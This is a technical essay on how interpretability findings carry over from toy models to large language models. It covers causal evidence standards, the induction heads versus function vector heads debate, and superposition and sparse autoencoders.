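### Where the comparison breaks down

Networks are in some ways much better experimental subjects than people. A researcher can copy a network, inspect its activations, and run it again on the same prompt with one activation changed. List couldn't see what the same dealer would have done with the same buyer at a different price, so he had to compare averages. Experiments on networks also avoid the bias that can arise when people choose whether to take part or drop out.

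The comparison is much less favourable for transfer. List could compare dealers in his laboratory with dealers at a show to see how the setting affected their behaviour. A toy model and a frontier model differ in more than setting, because they are different subjects with different parameters from different training. Transfer from one to the other always requires what Findley and colleagues call transportability, because the frontier model was never in the population that the researcher sampled.

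Researchers can separate the effect of the network from the effect of the task by studying a large language model on both the toy task and ordinary text. The first resembles an artefactual field experiment, in which professionals play the abstract game usually given to students, and the second is closer to a natural field experiment. If a mechanism found in a toy model also appears in the large model on the toy task but not on ordinary text, the task probably explains the difference. If it doesn't appear even on the toy task, the difference probably comes from the network.

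Selection is still a problem, although researchers now do all the selecting. Trott notes that the available models are not a representative sample of possible models, because most developers built them for particular research or commercial aims. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) reports that most circuit discovery has used models with at most around 8 billion parameters, the bottom of the third test level.

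### Which evidence supports which claim

All of this matters only if the original finding was right about the toy model. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts evidence using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder, whose rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung doesn't justify a claim on a higher one. In the paper's refusal example, y records whether the model refuses a request and h is the activity at some layer. An association means that `p(y | h)` differs from `p(y)`. An intervention compares `p(y)` with `p(y | do(h := h′))`, where "do" means that the researcher has set the activity to h′.

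| Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at a layer predict refusal | A probe can read refusal from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or it will work on new jailbreaks |
| On one prompt that got past the model's refusals, a particular change would have caused refusal | The change would have worked on that prompt | The change works on other prompts |

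Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims as very hard to verify. That seems too pessimistic for a claim about one exact edit on one prompt, because a researcher can make the edit and rerun the network. But a claim that a part was necessary is still hard to verify, because the researcher has to specify what the rest of the network should do without that part.

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 compare the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. In 53.5 per cent of cases the wording could imply more than the method showed, typically when researchers described a patching result with words such as "encodes" or "the circuit". Treating conventional phrases more leniently lowered the figure to 47 per cent. Seven language models that repeated the coding agreed only moderately on how strong the wording was, and the check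 against the original papers covered only 43 claims. Joshi and colleagues stress that the figure describes language, not the reliability of the findings. But loose wording makes it easy to confirm a modest claim in a larger model and then cite the result as evidence for a stronger one.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that researchers should state the assumptions behind their causal experiments, as econometricians do. Patching, for example, assumes that the patch doesn't switch on a pathway that is normally dormant. They cite a study by Makelov and colleagues in which patching the apparently correct direction for a feature changed behaviour as expected, but so did activating a direction at right angles to it. None of the ten papers Lin and Liu audited had a section on such assumptions, though six discussed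 them partially. Their further audit of 30 papers adds little on this point, because the coders worked from titles and abstracts.

An experiment can also show that a part matters without showing what it does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give an example from zebra finches in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. Briefly silencing one brain region disrupts a bird's song at once, but after permanent damage to that region the bird recovers. The sudden silencing upsets other circuits, so the experiment exaggerates the region's own contribution. Hu and colleagues advise researchers to state which operation they think a part performs, then predict what an intervention should change and what it should leave unchanged.

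### When two mechanisms count as the same

Suppose a researcher finds that heads 1 and 2 in the fourth layer of a small model link adjectives to their nouns. Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, uses this invented case to ask what another model could share with the first. It can't be the head numbers, which are arbitrary, so even the same model retrained from different starting weights might use other heads. Neuroscientists face a similar problem because every brain is unique, and they compare cells by properties such as gene expression, firing rate and connections. Trott proposes five axes for comparing mechanisms in networks:

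- **Functional:** the parts do the same job, so that removing them has similar effects on behaviour.
- **Developmental:** they form at a similar point in training.
- **Positional:** they sit in similar places, such as the middle layers.
- **Relational:** they interact with other parts of the network in similar ways.
- **Configurational:** they correspond to similar regions or shapes in the space of weights or activations.

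Trott considers only the functional axis strictly necessary, but thinks agreement on the others strengthens the case that two mechanisms are the same.

Trott tried out the developmental and positional axes on previous-token heads, which attend from each token to the one just before it. The experiment used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers also released snapshots from training and versions with different random starting weights, known as seeds. Trott took nine seeds at each of four sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters) and ran 16 snapshots of each on sentences from ten English stories. For head h and a sentence of n tokens, the score was

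```
R_h = (1 / (n − 1)) · Σ_{i=2..n} A_h(i, i−1)
```

where A_h(i, i−1) is the attention the head gives from token i to the previous token. A score of 1 would mean that the head always looked one token back.

Strong previous-token heads appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens, in all four model sizes. A single curve based only on the training step accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the highest score. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and faster, and their best heads reached higher scores. The heads' position was much less consistent than their timing. In the smallest model they tended to form in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others, and position varied even more between models of different sizes.

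The agreement in timing is striking, but all 36 networks came from one family and were trained on the same data, and a curve that rises once from low to high is fairly easy to fit. Trott also measured only which positions the heads attend to, so the study did not test the functional axis. Trott openly chose a mechanism simple enough to expect with confidence in very small models. That makes sense for a first trial, since there would be little hope of finding regularity in complicated mechanisms if this one had shown none, but we can infer little from it about how often other mechanisms recur.

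Comparing circuits by their parts can mislead in both directions. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task in which the model continues a repeated sequence, varying only how common the tokens were. The circuits looked different for rare and common tokens, but in every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most of them recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activity between rare and common tokens also didn't disrupt the computation. The methods weren't simply insensitive, since they did detect a difference in small transformers trained to use two different rules.

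Sheng and Fu found that apparent similarity can be just as fragile. They compared an ordinary transformer with one in which 75 per cent of the weights had to be zero. The lists of important attention heads overlapped heavily when a fixed rule broke ties in their scores, but much less when ties were broken at random. Groups of connections overlapped little throughout.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to test whether two networks share an algorithm without first describing it. They make variants of each network by altering parts that play no role in the task, so the variants should still work the same way. They then check whether a variant's internal representations resemble those of the network it came from more than those of the other network. If they don't, the score is close to 1. On small networks with hand-coded algorithms,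 pairs of sorting-based methods scored 0.43 on average, while a sorting method paired with a counting method scored 0.01. On a task about who receives an object in a sentence, the average scores were 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two families.

Sun and Toneva conclude that, for this task, researchers could interpret Pythia-160M instead of Pythia-2.8B. Work on toy models needs this kind of justification for studying a small model in place of a large one. However, the method requires knowing which parts of both networks don't matter, so researchers must first search the larger one for a circuit.

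### Five verdicts and a worked example

In a hypothetical example, a researcher studies a two-layer transformer trained on strings of round, square and curly brackets. She finds a head that seems to locate the last bracket still open and pass on its type, so that the model closes it correctly. She takes pairs of strings that differ only in that bracket and copies the head's output on one string into the model's run on the other. The model switches to the closing bracket that fits the first string in 94 of 100 pairs, compared with 1 of 100 when she copies the output of a randomly chosen head.

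The head might instead be tracking the last bracket *opened*, even if it is already closed. In the string `( [ ]`, the last bracket opened is the square one, but only the round one is still open. The researcher repeats the test on such strings, finds that the head tracks the round bracket, and keeps the name. She then looks for the same mechanism in an open-weight model of 8 billion parameters, using real program code. Before starting, she decides that a result within 10 percentage points of the original will count as the same size.

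| Verdict | Meaning | Invented result in the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Held in size | The mechanism recurs and its effect is about as large | Copying one head's output switches the bracket in 91 of 100 pairs |
| Held in kind | The mechanism recurs, but its effect differs in size or nobody has measured it | The switch occurs in 35 of 100 pairs, and other parts also carry the bracket's type |
| Held in part | Some steps recur, or the mechanism works on only some of the prompts | The switch occurs in 90 of 100 pairs within one line of code, but in 2 of 100 across several lines |
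| Failed | An adequate test finds no such mechanism, or a different one | The model closes brackets correctly, but an MLP layer tracks them and no head or group of heads passes on the type |
| Untested | Nobody has run a test that could decide | Some heads attend to open brackets, but she doesn't intervene on them |

A null result alone doesn't justify a verdict of "failed", because backup heads can hide the effect of intervening on any single head. The researcher would have to test heads in groups and check that the method finds the mechanism in a network known to contain it.

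Each verdict applies to one claim at one test level. If the switch occurs in 35 of 100 pairs, the claim that the larger model has such a head has held in kind at level 3, but the claim that one such head accounts for nearly all of the behavior has failed at that level. Both claims remain untested in any production model.

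## Induction heads: from two-layer networks to large language models

An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated text. If a story has already mentioned "Mrs Dursley", the head makes the model more likely to follow another "Mrs" with "Dursley". Elhage and colleagues discovered these heads in 2021 in two-layer attention-only transformers. A year later, much of the same team argued that induction heads might account for most of large models' ability to learn from a prompt. The discovery has held up well in larger models, but the claim about learning from a prompt has not.

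### How an induction head copies a token

Suppose a text contains A B, then some other tokens, then A again, and the model has to predict what comes next. In the circuit that Elhage and colleagues described, two heads in different layers produce the prediction in three steps:

1. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from B to the token just before it, and adds a record to B's residual stream that this token was A.
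2. In the later layer, the induction head at the second A looks for an earlier position with such a record of A. It finds B and attends to it.
3. The induction head copies B into the stream at the second A, which raises B's logit.

How much a head attends from position i to an earlier position j depends on a score, x_iᵀ W_QK x_j, where the learned matrix W_QK determines which vectors match. Let e(t_j) be the starting vector of the token at position j, and let P be the matrix that the previous-token head applies to whatever it moves. After that head has run, x_j is roughly e(t_j) + P e(t_{j−1}). If we ignore what the same head added at position i, the induction head's score is

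```
score(i, j) = e(t_i)ᵀ W_QK e(t_j) + e(t_i)ᵀ W_QK P e(t_{j−1})
```

The left-hand term compares the current token with the token at j. The right-hand term compares the current token with the token *before* j, and in an induction head this term is large when they match. The head therefore attends to the tokens that followed earlier copies of the current token.

An ordinary one-layer model can't do this, because all the heads in a layer read the stream before any of them has written to it. B's vector doesn't yet contain a record of A, so a head could find the earlier A but not the token that followed it. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues tested this explanation in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) by changing the architecture so that each head could match against a blend of each token and the one before it. This fills the role of the previous-token head without a second layer.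 One-layer models with this change became much better at using earlier text, an improvement that ordinary one-layer models never showed.

Other circuits can produce the same behaviour. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that a head in an earlier layer finds the previous occurrence of the current token and copies its position forward. The induction head then attends to the position after that one. They therefore defined induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token the first time (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying). This is a strict test because the model can't rely on knowing which words usually go together.

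### The jump during training

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. The smallest had a single layer, and the largest had 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. The researchers wanted to explain in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier parts of a text or prompt without changing its weights. They measured it by comparing the model's loss at the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. The loss on a token, in nats, is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that token.

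In every model with more than one layer, the drop in loss from position 50 to position 500 grew abruptly from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4. A drop of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the actual next token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, on a geometric average. The abrupt growth came after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, in the same window in which induction heads formed, and was large enough to leave a visible bump in the overall training curve.

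The changes in individual predictions also looked like the effect of induction heads. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, models became better at completing "Dursley" when the name recurred, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

Timing alone can't show that the heads caused the improvement, so Olsson and colleagues also ablated heads one at a time. In small attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads. They had no such ablations for their full-scale models, and graded their own evidence accordingly:

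| Claim | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The alternative explanation that "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" takes most seriously is that other heads that build on earlier layers might form at the same time as induction heads. A large model has room for many more of these heads than a small one, and together they could contribute more to in-context learning than induction heads do. With only about 15 snapshots of each large model, the researchers couldn't separate the two developments in time.

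### Induction heads in larger models

A common way to look for induction heads is to show a model a string of random tokens twice and measure how much each head, during the repeat, attends to the token that followed the current one the first time. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that the best heads in eight small open models scored between 0.869 and 0.978, compared with about 0.011 for a random head. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) reports scores of up to 0.98 in Llama-3-8B, where about 3 per cent of the heads, or roughly 30, scored at least 0.3. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) reports a small set of induction heads in OPT-66B.

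These scores measure only where a head attends, but an induction head must also copy, meaning it raises the logit of the token it attends to. In models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that attended to the right token but lowered its logit. Crosbie and Shutova selected heads by attention alone, so their count may include some of these. Bansal and colleagues also measured copying.

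The largest open-weight model with a published test for induction heads appears to be LLaMA-2-70B, which is slightly larger than OPT-66B. *FlexModel* (2023) searches for induction heads in LLaMA-2-70B to demonstrate its software for studying models spread over several GPUs. Much larger open-weight models are now available.

Larger models also contain induction heads that do more than copy literally. In their 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found one that helped with translation by attending to the English word whose French or German translation should come next. Another attended to earlier lines of the same type in a list where, for example, lines pairing a month with an animal were always labeled 0. Both heads also passed the test on random tokens.

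*A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models* (Saanum, Demircan and colleagues, 2025) studied sequences on which literal induction is not enough. The sequences were made of shuffled chunks such as *b c a* and *c b a*. The token after *c* is *a* in the first chunk and *b* in the second, so attending equally to everything that has followed *c* doesn't identify the next token. In Qwen2.5 models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, some induction heads in later layers, but not those in earlier layers, learned over the course of the sequence to attend to the token from the matching chunk. Ablating all the induction heads reduced the two smaller models to chance and made the largest perform much worse, while ablating the same number of other heads had little effect.

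They then ablated one previous-token head in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and measured the effect on an induction head in the next layer. Based on the circuit found in two-layer models, the induction head should no longer have been able to find the tokens that followed earlier copies of the current token. It still attended mostly to those tokens, but it could hardly pick out the one from the right chunk. Other heads may have supplied the identity of the previous token, while the ablated head carried information about the wider context. The parts of the toy circuit are recognisable in the larger model, but their roles are divided differently.

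In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Anthropic researchers Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced induction in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model. They gave it a passage that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The model completes the name in two stages, much like a two-layer transformer. Some heads first move information from "Aunt" to "Sally", so that the residual stream at "Sally" represents the name of an aunt. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names, particularly those of aunts or uncles, and copy "Sally".

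To test this, Kamath and colleagues suppressed the features for "name of an aunt or uncle" at "Sally", but only in the calculation of where a chosen set of heads would attend. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. They had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10 per cent of the heads, probably because other heads compensated. When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many.

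*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a broader survey of the same model, supports this account, although it did not ablate the heads. It found induction heads throughout the model's layers. Early ones often copied literally, while those in the middle layers matched more loosely. In one poem, a head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" because the two words share a vowel sound, then copied the line break as a literal induction head would. The match was loose only in how the head chose a position, the step that corresponds to W_QK in the two-layer circuit.

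### Two measures of in-context learning

Whether induction heads account for *most* in-context learning depends on the definition of in-context learning. Many researchers use the term for few-shot learning, in which a prompt contains several solved examples of a task followed by a new case, and measure how often the model solves the new case. Olsson and colleagues instead measured the drop in loss between two token positions, which later researchers call the token-loss difference. They chose this measure because it doesn't depend on a particular set of tasks, but acknowledged that it doesn't isolate specific behaviours.

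The token-loss difference covers all tokens, including names and phrases that recur in ordinary text, so literal copying can improve it greatly. Few-shot accuracy measures only whether the model answers the new case correctly. If the task is to capitalise a word that hasn't appeared before, the prompt doesn't contain the answer, so a head can't copy it.

One result in the original study already suggested that the two measures might diverge. After the jump, the token-loss difference was about 0.4 nats in both a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model. The large model predicted better at every position, but it gained most of its advantage within the first ten tokens. Subtracting one loss from the other cancels any advantage already present at position 50, so the measure doesn't capture much of what makes a large model better at using a prompt.

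### Function vector heads

Other research had meanwhile found a different mechanism for few-shot learning. Certain attention heads use the examples in a prompt to produce a function vector, which is a compact internal representation of a task, such as capitalising a word. If researchers extract this vector and add it to the model's activations on a prompt with no useful examples, the model will often perform the task anyway.

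Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared these heads with induction heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To identify function vector heads, they used a form of activation patching. They took prompts with ten solved examples and shuffled the answers, so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts for that task. The head's score is

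```
S = P(correct answer | shuffled prompt, head's output replaced)
    − P(correct answer | shuffled prompt)
```

Induction heads and function vector heads were mostly distinct. In seven of the models, no head ranked in the top 2 per cent on both scores, and in the rest the overlap was 5 to 15 per cent. But the scores were related. Function vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked similarly for function vectors. This complicates simple ablations, because removing the strongest induction heads also removes some heads that carry function vectors.

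Yin and Steinhardt therefore ran the ablations twice, removing between 1 and 20 per cent of all heads each time. In the first run they simply went down each ranking. Removing induction heads did more harm to few-shot accuracy than removing random heads, as Crosbie and Shutova had also found, but removing function vector heads did more harm still. In the second run they spared the top 2 per cent of the other kind:

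| Heads removed, with the other kind spared | Few-shot accuracy | Token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | About the same effect as random heads in models above 1 billion parameters | The larger effect in models above 345 million parameters, though its lead shrinks with size |
| Function vector heads | A large drop, with a growing gap between the two kinds as models get larger | The smaller effect in those models |

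In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, induction heads and function vector heads mattered about equally for few-shot accuracy. A researcher who studied only models of that size would miss how much more function vector heads matter in larger ones.

The separation is imperfect because sparing the function vector heads also spares heads that do both jobs. If induction contributes through these shared heads, the second run understates its contribution. Function vector scores don't rise consistently with model size, so only the ablations show these heads growing in importance. Also, 11 of the 12 models come from the Pythia and GPT-2 families. Still, function vector heads mattered more than induction heads for few-shot accuracy in both runs, so the main result doesn't depend on a single choice of method.

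The two mechanisms may be connected through training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, about when Trott saw strong previous-token heads form in the same family. Function vector heads appeared around step 16,000, and many of them had been induction heads earlier. Yin and Steinhardt saw no heads change in the other direction. They suggest that induction is an easier mechanism that helps the model learn the more useful function vector mechanism, but they did not test this by preventing induction heads from forming. If they are right, the jump that Olsson and colleagues observed marks an important stage in learning to use a prompt, even if the model later relies mostly on other heads.

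### Having the heads and relying on them

A head's strong induction score doesn't show that the model depends on that head. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) tried to strengthen induction by adding examples of copying to the training data. They trained models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on ordinary text, and others of the same sizes on the same kind of text mixed with strings of 20 random tokens, each followed by an exact copy. They used the same amount of computation for every model of a given size.

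In the two smaller sizes, the extra practice produced slightly more induction heads, and they appeared in earlier layers. At 1 billion parameters, however, the model trained only on ordinary text had more heads with a positive induction score and did better on 19 few-shot tasks. The practice made almost no difference on standard benchmarks at any size.

Sabry and Belz then ablated the top 2 per cent of induction heads in each layer, or the same number of random heads, and recorded the relative change in accuracy on the 19 tasks:

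| Parameters | Ordinary text: induction heads | Ordinary text: random heads | Added copying: induction heads | Added copying: random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

At every size, removing induction heads hurt performance less in models that had been trained on copying than in those that had not. Sabry and Belz think this training created redundant heads that could replace one another. The figures are noisy, since removing random heads from one of the smallest models improved its accuracy by 17 per cent. The ablations also removed function vector heads, so they can't show how much of the damage came from losing induction itself. But they do show that researchers can't infer how much a model depends on its induction heads from how active those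 heads are.

A model's architecture changes this dependence too. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) compared three models built to the scale of a 3-billion-parameter transformer and trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The first was an ordinary 36-layer transformer. The second started with four layers and grew to 36 as the researchers repeatedly duplicated blocks of layers, whose copies then trained separately. The third was a looped model, which has fewer parameters because it runs one block of eight layers twice on each pass.

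Growing the model also multiplied its induction heads. The grown model's 12 strongest induction heads descended from four heads in the original four-layer network, and ten of the 12 came from two heads that were already strong before the first duplication. When Kapl and colleagues ablated larger shares of the induction heads, the grown and looped models lost more than the ordinary one in both few-shot performance and token-loss difference.

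Yet in all three models, removing function vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, and the reverse was true for the token-loss difference. So the general pattern that Yin and Steinhardt found carried over to new kinds of model, but the degree of reliance on each kind of head did not. Other researchers have proposed that transformers instead learn from examples by carrying out something like gradient descent inside their layers.

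### Verdicts

The claim that induction heads exist in large models has **held in kind** at every level where researchers have tested it. At level 3, attention scores identify induction heads in models of up to 66 billion parameters, and ablations in Qwen2.5 confirm that they matter for continuing patterned sequences. At level 4, researchers have also intervened on the matching step itself in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The claim hasn't held in size, because a large model spreads the work over many heads, which often match meanings or sounds that a two-layer network doesn't represent.

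The verdict on the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning depends on the measure. For few-shot accuracy, the claim has **failed** at level 3, at least in the models of 1 to 7 billion parameters that Yin and Steinhardt examined, where function vector heads matter much more. For the token-loss difference, it has **held in part** at that level, because induction heads matter more than function vector heads, but nobody has shown that they produce most of the effect in a large model with MLPs. The claim remains **untested** at level 4 by either measure, since researchers traced individual prompts in Claude 3.5 Haiku but did not measure how much in-context learning the model loses without its induction heads.

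## Superposition: from a toy autoencoder to the features of large models

When Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku repeats "Sally", they suppressed features rather than neurons. Interpretability researchers had largely stopped analyzing individual neurons because so many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If a network mixes concepts this way, nobody can understand it by listing what each neuron does.

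For several years, the leading explanation was superposition: a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated this in networks small enough to check completely. Researchers have since used the toy model to support three claims about large models:

- They represent more features than they have dimensions.
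- This is why their single neurons look meaningless.
- A tool called a sparse autoencoder can recover their true features.

Evidence that neurons respond to several features does not establish that a network uses superposition, so each claim needs its own evidence. For example, suppose a network has two neurons and two features, and the features' directions are perpendicular to each other but at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Both neurons respond to both features, but there is no superposition because each feature has its own dimension.

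### Five features in two dimensions

The input to the toy model is a list of n numbers, x, each standing for the strength of one feature. Every x_i is zero with probability S and otherwise falls at random between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and tries to rebuild it:

```
h  = W x
x' = ReLU(Wᵀ h + b) = ReLU(Wᵀ W x + b)
```

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The i-th column of W, W_i, is the direction the network gives to feature i, and b contains learned offsets called biases. Training minimises the squared error (x_i − x'_i)², weighted by each feature's importance. The researchers generate the data, so they know the true features, which nobody knows for a language model.

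If the features are active most of the time, the network gives perpendicular directions to the m most important ones and ignores the rest. If there are two dimensions and five equally important features, each active only 5 per cent of the time, the network keeps all five and their directions form a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, and non-neighbouring ones are 144 degrees apart.

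To see how much the features interfere, give each direction length 1, set the biases to zero and switch on feature 1 alone, at full strength. Each entry of WᵀWx is then the cosine of the angle to feature 1:

| Feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before ReLU | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| After ReLU | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |

ReLU removes the negative interference, so the only error is a false reading of 0.31 on each neighbour. A negative bias reduces this error. With a bias of −0.25 and slightly longer vectors, so that W_i · W_i is 1.25, the model still outputs 1 for feature 1 but only 0.14 for each neighbour. However, it underestimates weak activations, outputting 0.38 for an activation of 0.5.

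Even without the biases, the pentagon's squared error averages only 0.06 when one feature is active at a random strength. A network that represented two features perfectly and ignored the other three would average 0.2.

Superposition depends on sparsity, because reconstruction fails badly when certain features are active together. If features 1 and 3 are both fully active, the outputs are 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, 0 and 0, so the largest output is for feature 2, which is inactive. When each feature is active 5 per cent of the time, about nine in ten inputs with any active feature have only one, compared with fewer than two in ten when each feature is active 50 per cent of the time.

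### Abrupt changes between regimes

The best arrangement changes suddenly as features become sparser. Take two features and one dimension. The network can set W = [1, 0], which represents the first feature perfectly and ignores the second, or W = [1, −1], which points them in opposite directions. Opposite features cause no error when only one is active, but they cancel when both are. If each is active with probability p, the first has importance 1 and the second importance I, and the biases are zero, the expected losses are

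```
ignore the second feature:   I · p / 3
use opposite directions:     (1 + I) · p² / 6
```

Using opposite directions is therefore best when p is below 2I / (1 + I). If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, the threshold is about 0.18. As p falls below this threshold, the best solution jumps directly from one arrangement to the other. Elhage and colleagues calculated such boundaries, trained ten networks at each setting, and found sharp changes with both methods. They call these phase changes, by analogy with melting ice.

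In a larger version, with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the features settled into a few exact shapes. The share of a dimension that each feature occupies is

```
D_i = |W_i|² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²
```

where Ŵ_i is W_i scaled to length 1. This gives one half for a pair of opposite features, two thirds for a triangle and two fifths for the pentagon, and the measured values clustered at these and a few other fractions.

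Elhage and colleagues thought the geometry might be partly specific to their model. They expected superposition and the mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons to be more likely to carry over.

The networks described so far have a linear hidden layer, which represents features as directions rather than as individual neurons. With a ReLU added to that layer, each neuron represented a single feature when features were common, and several when they were sparse enough. In another version, 40 neurons computed the absolute values of 100 features. Many of these neurons had a large weight for one main feature and small weights for others. Such a neuron appears to respond to a single feature at its strongest activations and to a mix of features at weaker ones.

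### Width and loss in language models

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used almost the same toy model to make a numerical prediction about large models. A language model's loss falls smoothly as the model gets bigger, and they wanted to know whether superposition explains how fast it falls. In their version of the toy model, the i-th most common feature appears with a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, so some features are much more common than others. They could control how many features the network kept by adjusting a training setting that shrinks or stretches the feature vectors.

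When the network kept only about as many features as it had dimensions, nearly all the loss came from the features it dropped. With α above 1, the loss was proportional to 1/m^(α−1), so it depended on how common the dropped features were. When the network kept all the features, the loss came from interference between them. The squared overlap between typical vectors in m dimensions is about 1/m, so doubling m should halve the loss. This prediction held for a wide range of feature frequencies, though not when a few features were far more common than the rest.

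Liu and colleagues then looked at four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and took its vector from the matrix that produces the logits. The average squared overlap between these vectors fell roughly as 1/m. They also fitted the models' losses to

```
L = C / m^a + L₀
```

where L₀ covers the loss that extra width can't remove, such as the real unpredictability of language. The toy model predicts a = 1, and the fit gave 0.91 ± 0.04. For Chinchilla, a model family from DeepMind, published scaling results implied 0.88 ± 0.06. At an exponent of 0.91, doubling the width removes about 47 per cent of the width-dependent loss, compared with the predicted 50 per cent.

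Few findings from toy models yield a number that can be checked in large models, and here the predicted number is close to the measured one. But the match is weaker evidence for superposition than it looks, because a model with more than 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary and a few thousand dimensions has to give its tokens overlapping vectors, whatever it learns. That overlap is little evidence of how the model represents features such as "name of an aunt".

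The total loss also includes errors made in the transformer layers. Wider models are usually deeper too, so Liu and colleagues have to assume that the error from the layers falls at about the same rate as the error from overlap. They acknowledge that they don't know how the layers' error depends on depth. They expect a different limit to become important between 70 and 700 billion parameters, because developers have mostly added layers instead of width in that range. Nobody has varied superposition in a large language model while holding its size fixed, which would test the cause directly.

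### Sparse autoencoders and their record

If a network compresses many features into fewer dimensions, a second network might be able to unpack them. Elhage and colleagues listed this among their possible remedies, and it became the main one. A sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector a from a language model and turns it into a much longer list of numbers, f, most of which are zero. It then rebuilds the vector from that list:

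```
f = ReLU(E a + c)
â = D f + d
loss = |a − â|² + λ Σ_i f_i
```

Training fits E, D, c and d. The error term favours an accurate copy, and the λ term penalises using many entries at once. Each column of D is a direction in the language model's activations, and researchers name it by reading the texts that activate its entry most strongly. They choose λ and the size of the full set of directions, called a dictionary, so a dictionary of a million directions isn't by itself evidence that the model has a million features.

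*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) applied the method to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. Human raters scored the resulting features as far more interpretable than the neurons. In 2024 Anthropic scaled the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model, and OpenAI scaled it to GPT-4.

| Model | Entries in the dictionary | What the dictionary left unexplained |
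|---|---|---|
| One-layer transformer | 4,096 in the main run | About 21% of the MLP layer's contribution to reducing the loss |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1, 4 and 34 million | Up to 35% of the variance in the activations |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | Enough to raise the loss to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the computation |

Some of the features in Claude 3 Sonnet clearly affected its behaviour. When Anthropic's researchers forced a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to a very high value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. But even the largest dictionary of features had big gaps. It had features for only about 60 per cent of London's boroughs, although Claude could name them all, and roughly two thirds of its 34 million entries never became active.

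The unexplained share can also sound smaller than it is. In a comment in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders into a language model usually made it predict no better than a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computation. Leo Gao, who had led OpenAI's work on GPT-4, basically agreed with this measure of the damage. Bushnaq pointed out that an autoencoder that captures only half of a model's features might still raise the loss by just a small fraction of a unit, because the last improvements in loss are the hardest to obtain.

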